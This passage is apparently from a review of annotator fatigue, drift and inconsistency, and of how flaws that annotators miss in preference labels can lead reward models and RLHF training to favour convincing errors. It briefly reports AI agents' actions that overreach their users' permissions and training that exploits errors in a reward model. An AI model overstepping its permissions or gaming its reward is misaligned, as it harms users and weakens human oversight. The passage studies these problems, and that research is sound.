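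The stakes are also lower for annotators, or at least less visible. A mammogram reader knows that a miss can harm a particular woman. English centres hold monthly reviews of cancers that appear between screenings, and readers audit their own results against their colleagues'. Annotators seldom learn what became of a label, which makes them more like laboratory volunteers. High stakes alone do not sustain performance, though, since baggage screeners face them and still miss more under heavy load.

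Warm-up is the most likely of the four to carry over to annotation. AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms* quotes Taylor-Phillips as saying that readers "seemed to get 'into the zone'". In real screening, readers became faster and stricter as they warmed up, but their d′ did not measurably improve. Annotators who behave the same way would wrongly flag more answers in the first 20 to 40 items after a long break, then flag fewer as they settle. If a project uses the start of the session as its baseline, its managers might mistake this fall in flags for fatigue.

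## Label quality over long annotation sessions

If annotators warm up as mammogram readers do, they should flag fewer items as a session goes on. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found this decline in tweet labels that Kern and colleagues had collected on Prolific, an online panel. With each later position in a batch of 50 tweets, the 908 annotators became 0.057 percentage points less likely to call a tweet hateful and 0.090 points less likely to call it offensive. By the fiftieth tweet, the total decline is about 2.8 points for hateful, which averaged roughly 30%, and 4.5 points for offensive, which averaged roughly 56%.

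Differences between annotators cannot explain the fall, because almost everyone worked through the whole batch. The slopes also hardly changed when Beck and colleagues controlled for the annotator, the batch or the arrangement of the questions. But nobody had established which tweets were hateful, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. Annotators may have overlooked insults late in the batch, or may have stopped flagging harmless tweets as they got used to the guidelines.

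The order of the tweets is a bigger problem. Beck and colleagues shuffled each batch only once, and all 15 people who labelled it saw that order. With 60 batches, each position holds just 60 different tweets, so the tweets in late positions may have been slightly milder by chance. The published standard errors (0.015 and 0.016 points per place) match what one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. But people who judge the same tweet tend to agree, so each extra label on it adds less information than a label on a new tweet. If we assume their kappa is 0.4, the true standard errors are larger by a factor of √(1 + 13.85 × 0.4), or about 2.6. The fall in "offensive" labels would then be a little over two standard errors from zero, and the fall in "hateful" labels about one and a half.

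Beck and colleagues found a downward slope for both labels in all five arrangements of the questions, though only five of the ten slopes were statistically significant. These results do not independently confirm one another, because all five groups saw the same tweets in the same order, and a run of mild tweets at the end would have lowered every slope. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom because the slopes did not differ between arrangements as carry-over effects would predict, but they acknowledge that their data cannot test the cause and that the randomisation may have failed.

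### Three students, seven batches

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-week annotation campaign. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets and then labelled seven batches of 500, while the software recorded the time of every label.

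Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that labels assigned by chance would fall evenly across the categories. Abdulmumin and colleagues say that an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets also saw agreement decline from batch to batch, but did not look into the cause.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling. Survey researchers call the extreme form straightlining, and Beck (2025) notes in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotation researchers have given it little attention.

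Runs can lengthen for a harmless reason, however. If tweets arrive in random order and label i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the average run is

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In random order, three equally common labels give an average run of 1.5 identical labels. The final dataset's mix of about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral gives 1.62, and a batch with 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral tweets would give 1.77. A modest change in the mix could therefore produce most of the increase without any loss of attention. To check this, a project can shuffle each annotator's labels within a batch and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

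Faster labeling does not explain the falling agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when kappa stayed stable. Annotators also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. Tweet length made little difference either.

The strongest predictor was how far apart in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

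| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context, with similar energy levels and similar readings of borderline cases. They recommend that projects set a short window for labeling each batch.

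A lack of independence would explain the top row better. Abdulmumin and colleagues state that the students worked independently and could not see each other's labels. But if two people start together and one takes a second longer per tweet, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. Something must have kept three students synchronized for 901 tweets. If they had only worked on the same afternoon, many more tweets would have been labeled between a minute and an hour apart. The students may have sat together and talked about the tweets, which the software could not prevent. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprising because Abdulmumin and colleagues say the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous in this task.

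The drop in kappa from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.80 might then show only that the students had stopped working side by side. If tweets labelled together have a kappa of 0.98 and tweets labelled separately on the same day have 0.80, a batch in which two-thirds were labelled together would have a kappa of 0.92. Short windows for each batch could therefore raise agreement by making the labels less independent, without making them more accurate.

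The remaining fall, from 0.80 to about 0.60, must have another cause. Long sessions are unlikely to be the cause, because the students split the later batches into more sessions with longer rests, so their time on task was probably shorter when agreement was lowest. Drift is more plausible, since standards can diverge over several weeks. Drift could explain the lower kappa for gaps longer than a day, but it would not explain why kappa drops as soon as the gap exceeds a minute and then stays the same for gaps of minutes and hours.

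The timing of the changes fits the academic calendar. The first three batches fell in ordinary lecture weeks, the fifth overlapped with end-of-quarter deadlines, and in the seventh the three labels for a tweet were on average more than 20 days apart. Coursework would explain why the students spread out their work, and it may have left them tired or less interested. But deadline pressure and drift both increased between March and May, so a single campaign in one term cannot separate their effects. The comparison by time gap also pools all the batches, so the tweets with the longest gaps come mostly from batches in which other conditions had changed too.

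### Stable accuracy in crowd work

Crowd workers on much larger projects showed no comparable decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied three image-labelling tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, over three to nine months. They compared each worker's accuracy at the beginning and end of their time on the project, including only people who had completed at least 100 tasks of three or four minutes each.

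| Task | Workers analysed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe parts of a picture | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Write questions and answers about a picture | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Check other workers' questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Other workers decided by majority vote whether a description or answer was right. In the checking task, a judgement counted as accurate if it matched the majority of three. Checkers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per judgement to under 3.4.

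This is good evidence against a large loss of quality over a campaign, but it is little help in detecting a vigilance decrement within sessions. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole involvement with the task, so any tenth of that period may contain the beginnings and ends of many sessions. If detection fell during every session and recovered after every break, accuracy would be reduced equally at the start and end of the project, and the line would still look flat.

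Accuracy can also stay stable while checkers miss more flaws. About 12% of the questions and answers were wrong, so if a checker's hit rate fell from 80% to 70%, accuracy would drop by only 1.2 points. A fall in the false alarm rate from 10% to 8% would more than make up for that.

Some workers kept their accuracy but put in less thought. Hata and colleagues found that about 7% of workers who described pictures, and 2% of those who wrote questions, settled into generic phrases that were true of almost any image. A project that asks annotators to justify their ratings could check for this by tracking how often each person reuses wording.

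To find out whether workers aim for the minimum acceptable quality, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 people. Each task had 58 yes-or-no judgements about image descriptions, three of which were planted items. To have their work accepted, some workers had to get 96% of their last 30 planted items right, while others needed only 70%. Half of the workers in each group could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers did not put in less effort when the threshold was lower.

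The planted items were blatant, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a photograph of a woman in a white dress, so they could reveal lapses but not a weaker ability to make fine distinctions. Hata and colleagues also showed that a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 points, and concluded that projects can reduce their checks on workers who start well. That is reasonable for errors this obvious, but learning how people perform in the third hour of a session still requires testing them then.

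### Who leaves and who stays

The 96% threshold mainly affected who kept working. Of the 267 people who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped once their score had dropped below 96%. Under the 70% threshold, almost everyone carried on after falling below it, and many brought their score back above 96%. Fewer than 10% of all participants were still working by the fiftieth task.

Departures like these can hide a decline. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators hold a hit rate of 85% for a whole session, while the other 40 fall from 85% to 65%. If everyone stays, the average ends at 77%. If 30 of the 40 leave before the end, the average for those who remain is 82%, so an 8-point fall looks like a 3-point fall.

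Hata and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each worker's later work with their earlier work. But they left out anyone who stopped before 100 tasks, which was more than 95% of workers on the checking task. They suggest that their workers stopped or took a break whenever they felt tired, as mammogram readers in England can, so the results may not apply to contractors on fixed shifts.

Several smaller studies compare the quality of people's work with how much of it they did, and selection affects these studies more. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), where crowd workers matched items from two lists, those who completed more tasks were slightly more accurate, but the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), workers marked disease names in medical abstracts. Their average F-score,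 which combines the share of disease names they found with the share of their marks that were right, was 0.76. The 23 people who completed more than 100 abstracts averaged 0.79. The organisers blocked only one worker for poor results on embedded test questions, so nearly all the others who stopped early did so by choice. Practice could have raised the most active workers' scores, or people who were good at the task may have liked it more.

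*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) found the opposite pattern among crowd workers who clicked on the centres of cells in images. Workers who labelled a very large number of images were less precise, and the paper suggests that they may have worked too fast or too carelessly. It also notes that the study could measure quality only for people who chose to take part.

Anything that changes how long people stay can change the apparent quality of their labels. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an image-labelling campaign with 23 accounts, mostly belonging to students. Labellers worked for a median of 118 minutes in a remote session with game elements and 95 minutes in a similar session without them, at about the same pace. But the session with game elements was also open for longer (4.1 hours against 2.9), so the game elements may not be why people worked longer.

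### Learning and the first hour

New annotators improve while they work, which can offset or hide a vigilance decrement. Hata and colleagues saw a very brief learning curve over the first few tasks, after which accuracy levelled off. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. They also had 44 students label tweets about a presidential debate, and separated an early phase, when the time per tweet drops quickly, from a late phase, when it hardly changes. To avoid the effects of fatigue, they dropped any tweets an annotator labelled after these two phases. This makes sense for a study of learning, but it removes the labels that could have shown a decline.

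Faster work can also mean less checking. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes workers who judged whether public statements were true and could search the web for evidence. They ran fewer searches as they moved through their statements. Across four rounds of data collection, the average time per statement fell from 222 seconds to 140, and later rounds produced poorer judgements. The thesis lists fatigue, boredom and learning as possible explanations for the fall in searches. Learning may let someone recognise a familiar claim without looking it up. But an annotator who checks a chatbot's facts and stops searching for any other reason will miss some false claims, however alert they remain.

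In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of statements about COVID-19, workers who returned for another round did as well as or better than those who took part only once, apart from a few small exceptions in the fourth round. They had chosen to return, so this comparison again does not separate the effect of experience from that of selection.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in one of the few studies of chatbot conversations, *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, conclude that annotators "begin showing signs of fatigue after an hour of annotating", but they report no measure of fatigue over time. Ten employees of a technology company labelled customers' exchanges with a shopping chatbot, using a new labelling tool for 25 minutes and a spreadsheet for another 25. Each session lasted about 75 minutes, but participants labelled for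 only 50 of them. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes, whichever tool came second, which Henley and Piorkowski attribute to learning. Their remark about fatigue may reflect what they saw during the sessions, but it is too weak a basis for setting a time limit.

Limits based on the number of items are no better supported. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* found no figures on how fatigue affects performance in specific tasks, and assumed for a simulation that fatigue sets in after 50 annotations. The daily limit in *BanglaMemeX* was about the same, but its annotators worked for six to seven hours, or one meme every eight or nine minutes. Beck's annotators judged the same number of tweets in a single sitting. A limit of 50 items therefore means very different things in the three cases, and a project would do better to measure fatigue in its own annotators.

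### Testing a project's own logs

A project needs the time of every label and the order in which each annotator saw the items. It also needs a rule for what counts as a break, such as the pauses of 15 or 20 minutes in the mammogram studies. The regression for position effects can then include two clocks:

flag = item + annotator + β × items since the last break + δ × items since the campaign began + error

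A break resets the first clock but not the second, so β is the change with time on task and δ is the change from learning or drift. If annotators flag fewer items at the end of every session and recover by the start of the next, β is negative and δ is near zero. If they flag less because they have learned the guidelines, the lower rate carries over to the next session. The two effects can be separated only if annotators take breaks at different points in the campaign, and the method still needs a separate random order for each annotator. Abdulmumin and colleagues published the timestamps of their labels, so other researchers could try this on the Setswana tweets.

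Showing an annotator the same item twice tests more directly than the regression whether their labels change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to do this. Two of its authors read 1,000 research-paper sentences containing "rather than" and recorded whether each use annoyed them. For each annotator and batch, 40 early items returned later under new identifiers, mixed in with the rest. One annotator gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other 84%.

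These percentages alone do not reveal drift, because people also change their minds at random. The direction of the changes is more useful. Suppose an annotator sees 80 repeated items and changes 19 labels. If 15 of the changes go from "flawed" to "sound" and 4 go the other way, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the annotator has probably become less willing to call an item flawed. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of drift.

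Repeats within a batch can also miss slower changes. Few of the repeated labels moved into or out of "annoying", but one annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. That annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first 1,000 sentences and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The sets contained different sentences in a different mix, so the rise could have other causes. If drift is a concern, annotators should relabel some first-week sentences in the last week. Random order also helps, because a change in an annotator's standard then affects all the compared groups about equally.

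Hidden repeats, like kappa, measure only consistency. The reference images shown throughout the environmental campaign to monitor agreement across sessions also measure only consistency, as its authors acknowledge.

Planted items fill that gap. The simplest reliable design uses two sets of equal size, each with flawed and sound items. Half of the annotators see set A early in the session and set B late, and the other half see them in the reverse order. Nobody sees an item twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Planted flaws should make up the same share of items in both periods, since people detect more flaws when flaws seem common.

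### How many flawed items a test needs

Most projects will find that they have too few known flaws. To compare a hit rate of p₁ early in the session with one of p₂ later, the number of flawed items needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 7.84 × 37, or about 290. If 5% of items are flawed, the project needs about 5,800 items from each period.

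| Fall in the hit rate | Flawed items per period | Items per period if 5% are flawed | Items per period if 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 5,800 | 14,500 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 54,500 |
| 88.6% to 84.8% | 1,250 | 25,000 | 62,500 |

The last row shows the fall that Backmann and colleagues estimated for Norwegian radiologists between the 10th and the 200th mammogram. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in an annotation project.

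The formula treats every judgement as independent, but annotators differ in how much they decline. Twenty people who each judge 15 flawed items per period therefore give a more trustworthy answer than two people who each judge 145. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which a project needs to tell whether annotators are judging more strictly or have become worse at distinguishing flawed items from sound ones.

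The annotation time needed depends on how long each item takes. At three seconds per picture, 5,800 image labels take less than five hours. Comparing two chatbot answers that total a thousand words takes at least four minutes, so an annotator completes about 15 comparisons an hour. If 5% of comparisons contain a flaw, that is fewer than one flawed comparison an hour on average. The project would need the first and third hours of about 387 sessions, which is 19 or 20 sessions for each of 20 annotators, or about four working weeks. Planting flaws in 20% of the items would cut this to about five sessions each, but it would measure how well annotators detect flaws that are four times as common as in their ordinary work.

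## Missed flaws in model outputs and what training learns from them

Testing whether annotators miss more flaws as a session goes on requires hundreds of known flaws, and studies of people who judge model outputs seldom include that many. The evidence on this work includes a per-hour figure for preference labels, some findings on item order and a long record of code reviews, but much of the rest is self-report or assertion.

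*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports how quickly annotation quality fell over long sessions. Fifteen professional annotators, in three groups of five, compared pairs of answers from language models. One group chose the better answer, another used a five-point scale, and the third moved sliders to show how strongly they supported and opposed each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. Du concludes that the sliders, which let people express hesitation, cause less fatigue.

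These rates are reported without a scale or a margin of error, so it is unclear what they measure. One possibility is how often annotators repeat their own choice when they see a pair again a week later, which was 73% in the first group. If so, a steady loss of 0.08 an hour would reduce them to guessing in under three hours, which is hard to believe of trained professionals. With five people in a group, one or two annotators who tire unusually slowly could also explain the difference between the methods. The figures are weak evidence that quality falls during preference labelling, and weaker evidence of how fast it falls.

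The slight assimilation that Mathur and colleagues found is the most direct evidence on item order, because their workers rated the output of translation systems. Chatbot answers are longer and more varied than single translated sentences, so the effect on their ratings could be larger or smaller.

### Reviewing code written by AI agents

The largest measured change in how people judge model outputs concerns code. An AI coding agent proposes a change to a software project, and a human reviewer approves it, requests changes or only comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They made 11,429 reviews over about seven months. When Yu and colleagues split each person's record at its midpoint, the approval rate was 30.1% in the first half and 36.8% in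 the second. The gap was wider between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their code less closely. They checked several other explanations. Approval of human-written proposals in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' proposals had not become shorter either. The number of reviews a person had done also predicted approval better than the date did when a statistical model included both.

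None of these checks rules out that the agents' code improved. All four agents in the main analysis received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of defects. They put most weight on the finding that reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, a correlation of −0.56. But careful reviewers would produce the same pattern if the code got better, because they would find less to criticize and approve more of it. The comparison of experience with date is also fragile, because the two always rise together within one person's record and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to tell them apart.

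The shift developed over weeks or months, so whatever its cause, it is closer to drift than to a vigilance decrement. The data do not record individual sessions. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time spent waiting in the queue, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

### Approving an agent's actions

Agents that run commands or edit files often ask their users for permission first, and a long task can produce hundreds of requests. Most are harmless and look alike, so approving them is more like a laboratory vigilance task than comparing essays is, though users do control the pace when the agent has to wait for their answer.

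People miss many bad requests even in short experiments. In an exploratory analysis in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an agent's actions let through 96 of the 238 (40.3%) that went beyond what the agent should have done, though each participant saw only seven such actions. Another group, who had written permission rules in advance, approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Because the rules determined which actions this group saw, we can't conclude from the higher rate that writing rules makes people careless.

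Experiments on permission prompts are often too short to show a vigilance decrement. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces. That design can show which interface helps people notice an unsafe request, but 12 decisions are too few to show a decline in vigilance.

Evidence about longer periods comes mainly from users' own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said that they checked less when the stakes were low, they had little time or they trusted the AI, and some had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. Fatigue could explain any of these accounts, but so could a rested person's decision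 that checking was not worth the effort.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompting, which the paper attributes to decision fatigue. But the reports do not record whether users were tired, so the 80 could include people who turned the prompts off on the first morning because they found them annoying, as well as people worn down by hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could not reasonably have worked out, so rest would not have helped.

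Other publications assert or assume that fatigue has an effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls fatigue a "physiological inevitability" and recommends rotating people between tasks. It also suggests treating faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a sign of fading attention. But crowd workers who checked image descriptions got faster without becoming less accurate, so speed alone is a poor warning sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length survey, names fatigue among the things that change human judgements and lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data, but measures neither. In *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a system that accounted for fatigue when assigning items reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and their performance was set to drop by 2% or 4% when tired.

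### The hypothesis of rater state bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk approach the problem from the other end, by asking what sustained strain among annotators might do to the finished model. They define three terms:

- A rater state shift is a systematic, lasting change in an annotator's state, including mood and attention, that working conditions and wider pressures produce.
- A rater state confound is a label that reflects this state instead of a stable judgement of the answers.
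- Correlated rater state bias occurs when such confounds are correlated across annotators, for example because they share a vendor, a schedule and the same disturbing material.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis concerns distress more than missed errors. They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. They expect this preference to grow as annotators see more distressing content, but outsiders cannot test that without the developers' records of individual annotators.

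The audit they propose would instead test models, by putting 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and collecting five answers to each prompt from every version. The prompts would be split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how often it refers to therapy. This would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether emotional style differs between kinds of prompt and stages of training.

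There are no measured or simulated results yet. The paper presents its numbers as worked examples with assumed values. Even a positive result would not be evidence that tired or distressed people caused the style, because another AI model, GPT-4o, gave the preference ratings for the newly generated answers used to train the second version of Tulu 3. Attributing the style to annotators would require records of individual raters or an experiment that varied their working conditions.

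### Annotators who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an annotator scored two nearly identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9% of 683 such pairs in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and in 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

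In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed only four to confusion or careless reading. In one of these, the annotator gave 47 points to an answer that merely repeated the question, and 1 point to the same answer on another occasion.

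This division depends on how the researchers interpreted each case. An annotator who scores a good greeting 10 may have no opinion about greetings, or may have been thinking of something else. Ghafouri and colleagues consider inattention as a rival explanation, but argue that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. This rules out annotators who read nothing, but it is less convincing about occasional lapses, because an annotator who skips 15% of items would still pass three blatant checks about 61% of the time.

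The errors also leaned toward lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inattentive annotators who let harmful items through would produce lower ratings. The rating scale itself would also link low ratings with inconsistency, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

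The analysis cannot show whether fatigue was involved, because it compares different people instead of the same people early and late in a session, and it does not use time on task. But it gives a reason not to assume that unreliable annotators' errors cancel out.

### When errors cancel out

Errors cancel out if an annotator who is not paying attention chooses at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model annotators this way. With probability η (eta), the annotator treats a comparison carefully and prefers answer A with some probability p. Otherwise the annotator tosses a coin, so

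P(A wins) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If annotators prefer A 90% of the time when they are careful, but are careful on only 60% of comparisons and guess on the rest, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74% of the time. A's lead is smaller, but A still wins most of the time as long as the share of careful comparisons, η, is above zero. A project that collects enough labels will therefore learn the right order.

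Such noise still shrinks the lead, so more labels are needed to detect it. Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained model noticeably worse. The noise is "harmless" only in the sense that it does not favour one kind of answer.

### When errors favour the flawed answer

An annotator who overlooks a flaw usually reads both answers and chooses the one that seems better for other reasons, rather than choosing at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferring fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, along with preferring longer answers, which contain more claims that could be false.

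Suppose an annotator compares a plain, sound answer with a more polished one that contains a subtle flaw. The annotator spots the flaw with probability q and then rejects the polished answer. If they miss it, they choose the polished answer with probability 0.7. The polished answer therefore wins with probability 0.7 × (1 − q).

Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores reflects how often one is preferred over the other. If annotators prefer the sound answer with probability P, its score should exceed the flawed answer's by ln(P/(1 − P)). The last column of the table shows how often the flawed answer would win if annotators who missed the flaw chose either answer with equal probability.

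| Chance of spotting the flaw (q) | Flawed answer wins | Sound answer's lead in reward | Flawed answer wins with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 1.82 | 10% |
| 60% | 28% | 0.94 | 20% |
| 40% | 42% | 0.32 | 30% |
| 20% | 56% | −0.24 | 40% |

If annotators who miss the flaw choose at random, the flawed answer never wins more than half of the comparisons. If they choose it 70% of the time because it is more polished, it wins more than half once q, the probability that an annotator catches the flaw, falls below 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29. The reward model then scores the flawed answer higher, and more labels of the same kind increase its confidence. The threshold rises with the preference for polish. It is about 0.17 if annotators who miss the flaw choose the polished answer 60% of the time, and about 0.44 if they choose it 90% of the time.

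The reversal also requires the flawed answer to be more polished than the other. If the two read equally well, annotators who miss the flaw choose at random. The dangerous flaws are therefore those that make an answer more attractive. An invented citation does this because it looks better than admitting to knowing of no source, but a misspelt name does not.

Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some comparisons twice to catch those who answer at random. This check would not catch an annotator who misses every flaw and always picks the more polished answer, because their choices would be consistent.

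### What optimisation adds

Developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour, so it doesn't simply copy the win rates. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the ideal outcome multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A reward lead of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of the better-scored answer by exp(Δr/λ).

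Suppose the sound and the flawed answer are equally likely before training. With λ = 1, the chatbot would give the flawed answer exactly as often as it won comparisons. A weaker penalty, λ = 0.25, exaggerates the differences:

| Chance of spotting the flaw | Flawed answer wins | Flawed answer's share after training, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 28% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% |
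| 20% | 56% | 72% |

Training nearly eliminates the flaws that annotators usually spot, while the ones they rarely spot become more common. The flaws left in the next round would then be mostly the kinds annotators are worst at noticing. Those flaws may also be rare overall, which makes people even less likely to report them.

Time on task affects training through the average rate at which annotators spot flaws. Suppose fresh annotators spot two kinds of flaw 80% of the time. Late in the session they still spot the first kind 80% of the time, but the second only 20%. If half of the labels come from late in sessions, the pooled rate for the second kind is 50%, and answers that contain it win 35% of their comparisons. Sound answers still win most comparisons, so the labels look normal. But with λ = 0.25, the first kind of flaw remains in 0.07% of answers and the second in about 8%, more than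 a hundred times as many. Training therefore does least to correct the flaws that annotators miss when tired.

A drop from 80% to 20% is much larger than the declines measured in professional inspectors. If the hit rate for the second kind of flaw fell only to 70% late in the session, roughly the loss in Mackworth's observers, the flaw would remain in 0.2% of answers, three times as many as without the decline but still few.

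Real training would not follow these figures exactly. The formula describes an ideal optimum, and a reward model scores new answers by generalising from the pairs it has seen, so it may not sharply distinguish flaws that annotators catch from flaws they miss. Experimental evidence supports the broader concern that optimisation exploits errors in the reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained models against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a larger one that stood in for the truth. The imperfect model's score kept rising after the larger model's score had started to fall. The errors in that experiment did not come from tired annotators, so it does not show that fatigue leads to this exploitation.

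### Fatigue or difficulty

The calculation does not include time on task. A q of 0.2 could describe an exhausted annotator or a rested one who has three minutes for the whole task and reads a wrong date in an unfamiliar subject. The participants who approved 40% of the overreaching actions had barely started. Difficulty alone can reverse a preference, so a project with perfect working hours could still train a model to make convincing mistakes.

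Fatigue matters most for flaws whose detection rate, q, is near the threshold at which the preference reverses. If time on task lowers q by 10 percentage points for every label, a flaw that fresh annotators spot 33% of the time drops to 23%, and the flawed answer's win rate rises from 47% to 54%. For a flaw that they spot 80% of the time, the win rate rises from 14% to 21%, so the flawed answer still usually loses. In this example, fatigue reverses the preference only for flaws that fresh annotators catch between 29% and 39% of the time. It weakens the penalty for flaws they catch more often, and strengthens an existing preference for the flawed answer when they catch the flaw less often.

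The harm also depends on how annotators choose when they stop reading. If they pick the first answer and the project randomises the order, their lapses do little harm because the choices are random. If they pick the longer answer, their lapses have the same effect as a preference for polish.

### Whether averaging helps

Projects often collect several labels per comparison and take the majority, which reduces errors as long as each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. With q at 0.6, the flawed answer wins 28% of comparisons with one annotator but 19% of majority votes among three independent annotators. With q at 0.2, majority voting raises the flawed answer's win rate, from 56% with one annotator to 59% with three, 61% with five and 89% with 101.

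Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about strain. If a fraction f of the labels come from people whose probability of choosing an answer has shifted by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many labels the project buys. In one of their examples, the probability shifts by 15 percentage points for a fifth of the labels, which turns a 50% preference into 53%. This gives the favoured answer a reward lead of about 0.12, which would multiply its odds by about 1.6 with λ = 0.25.

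This can happen even if annotators do not influence one another, but similarities between them make the shift harder to measure. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preferences, so the example only illustrates how much correlation can reduce the effective sample size.

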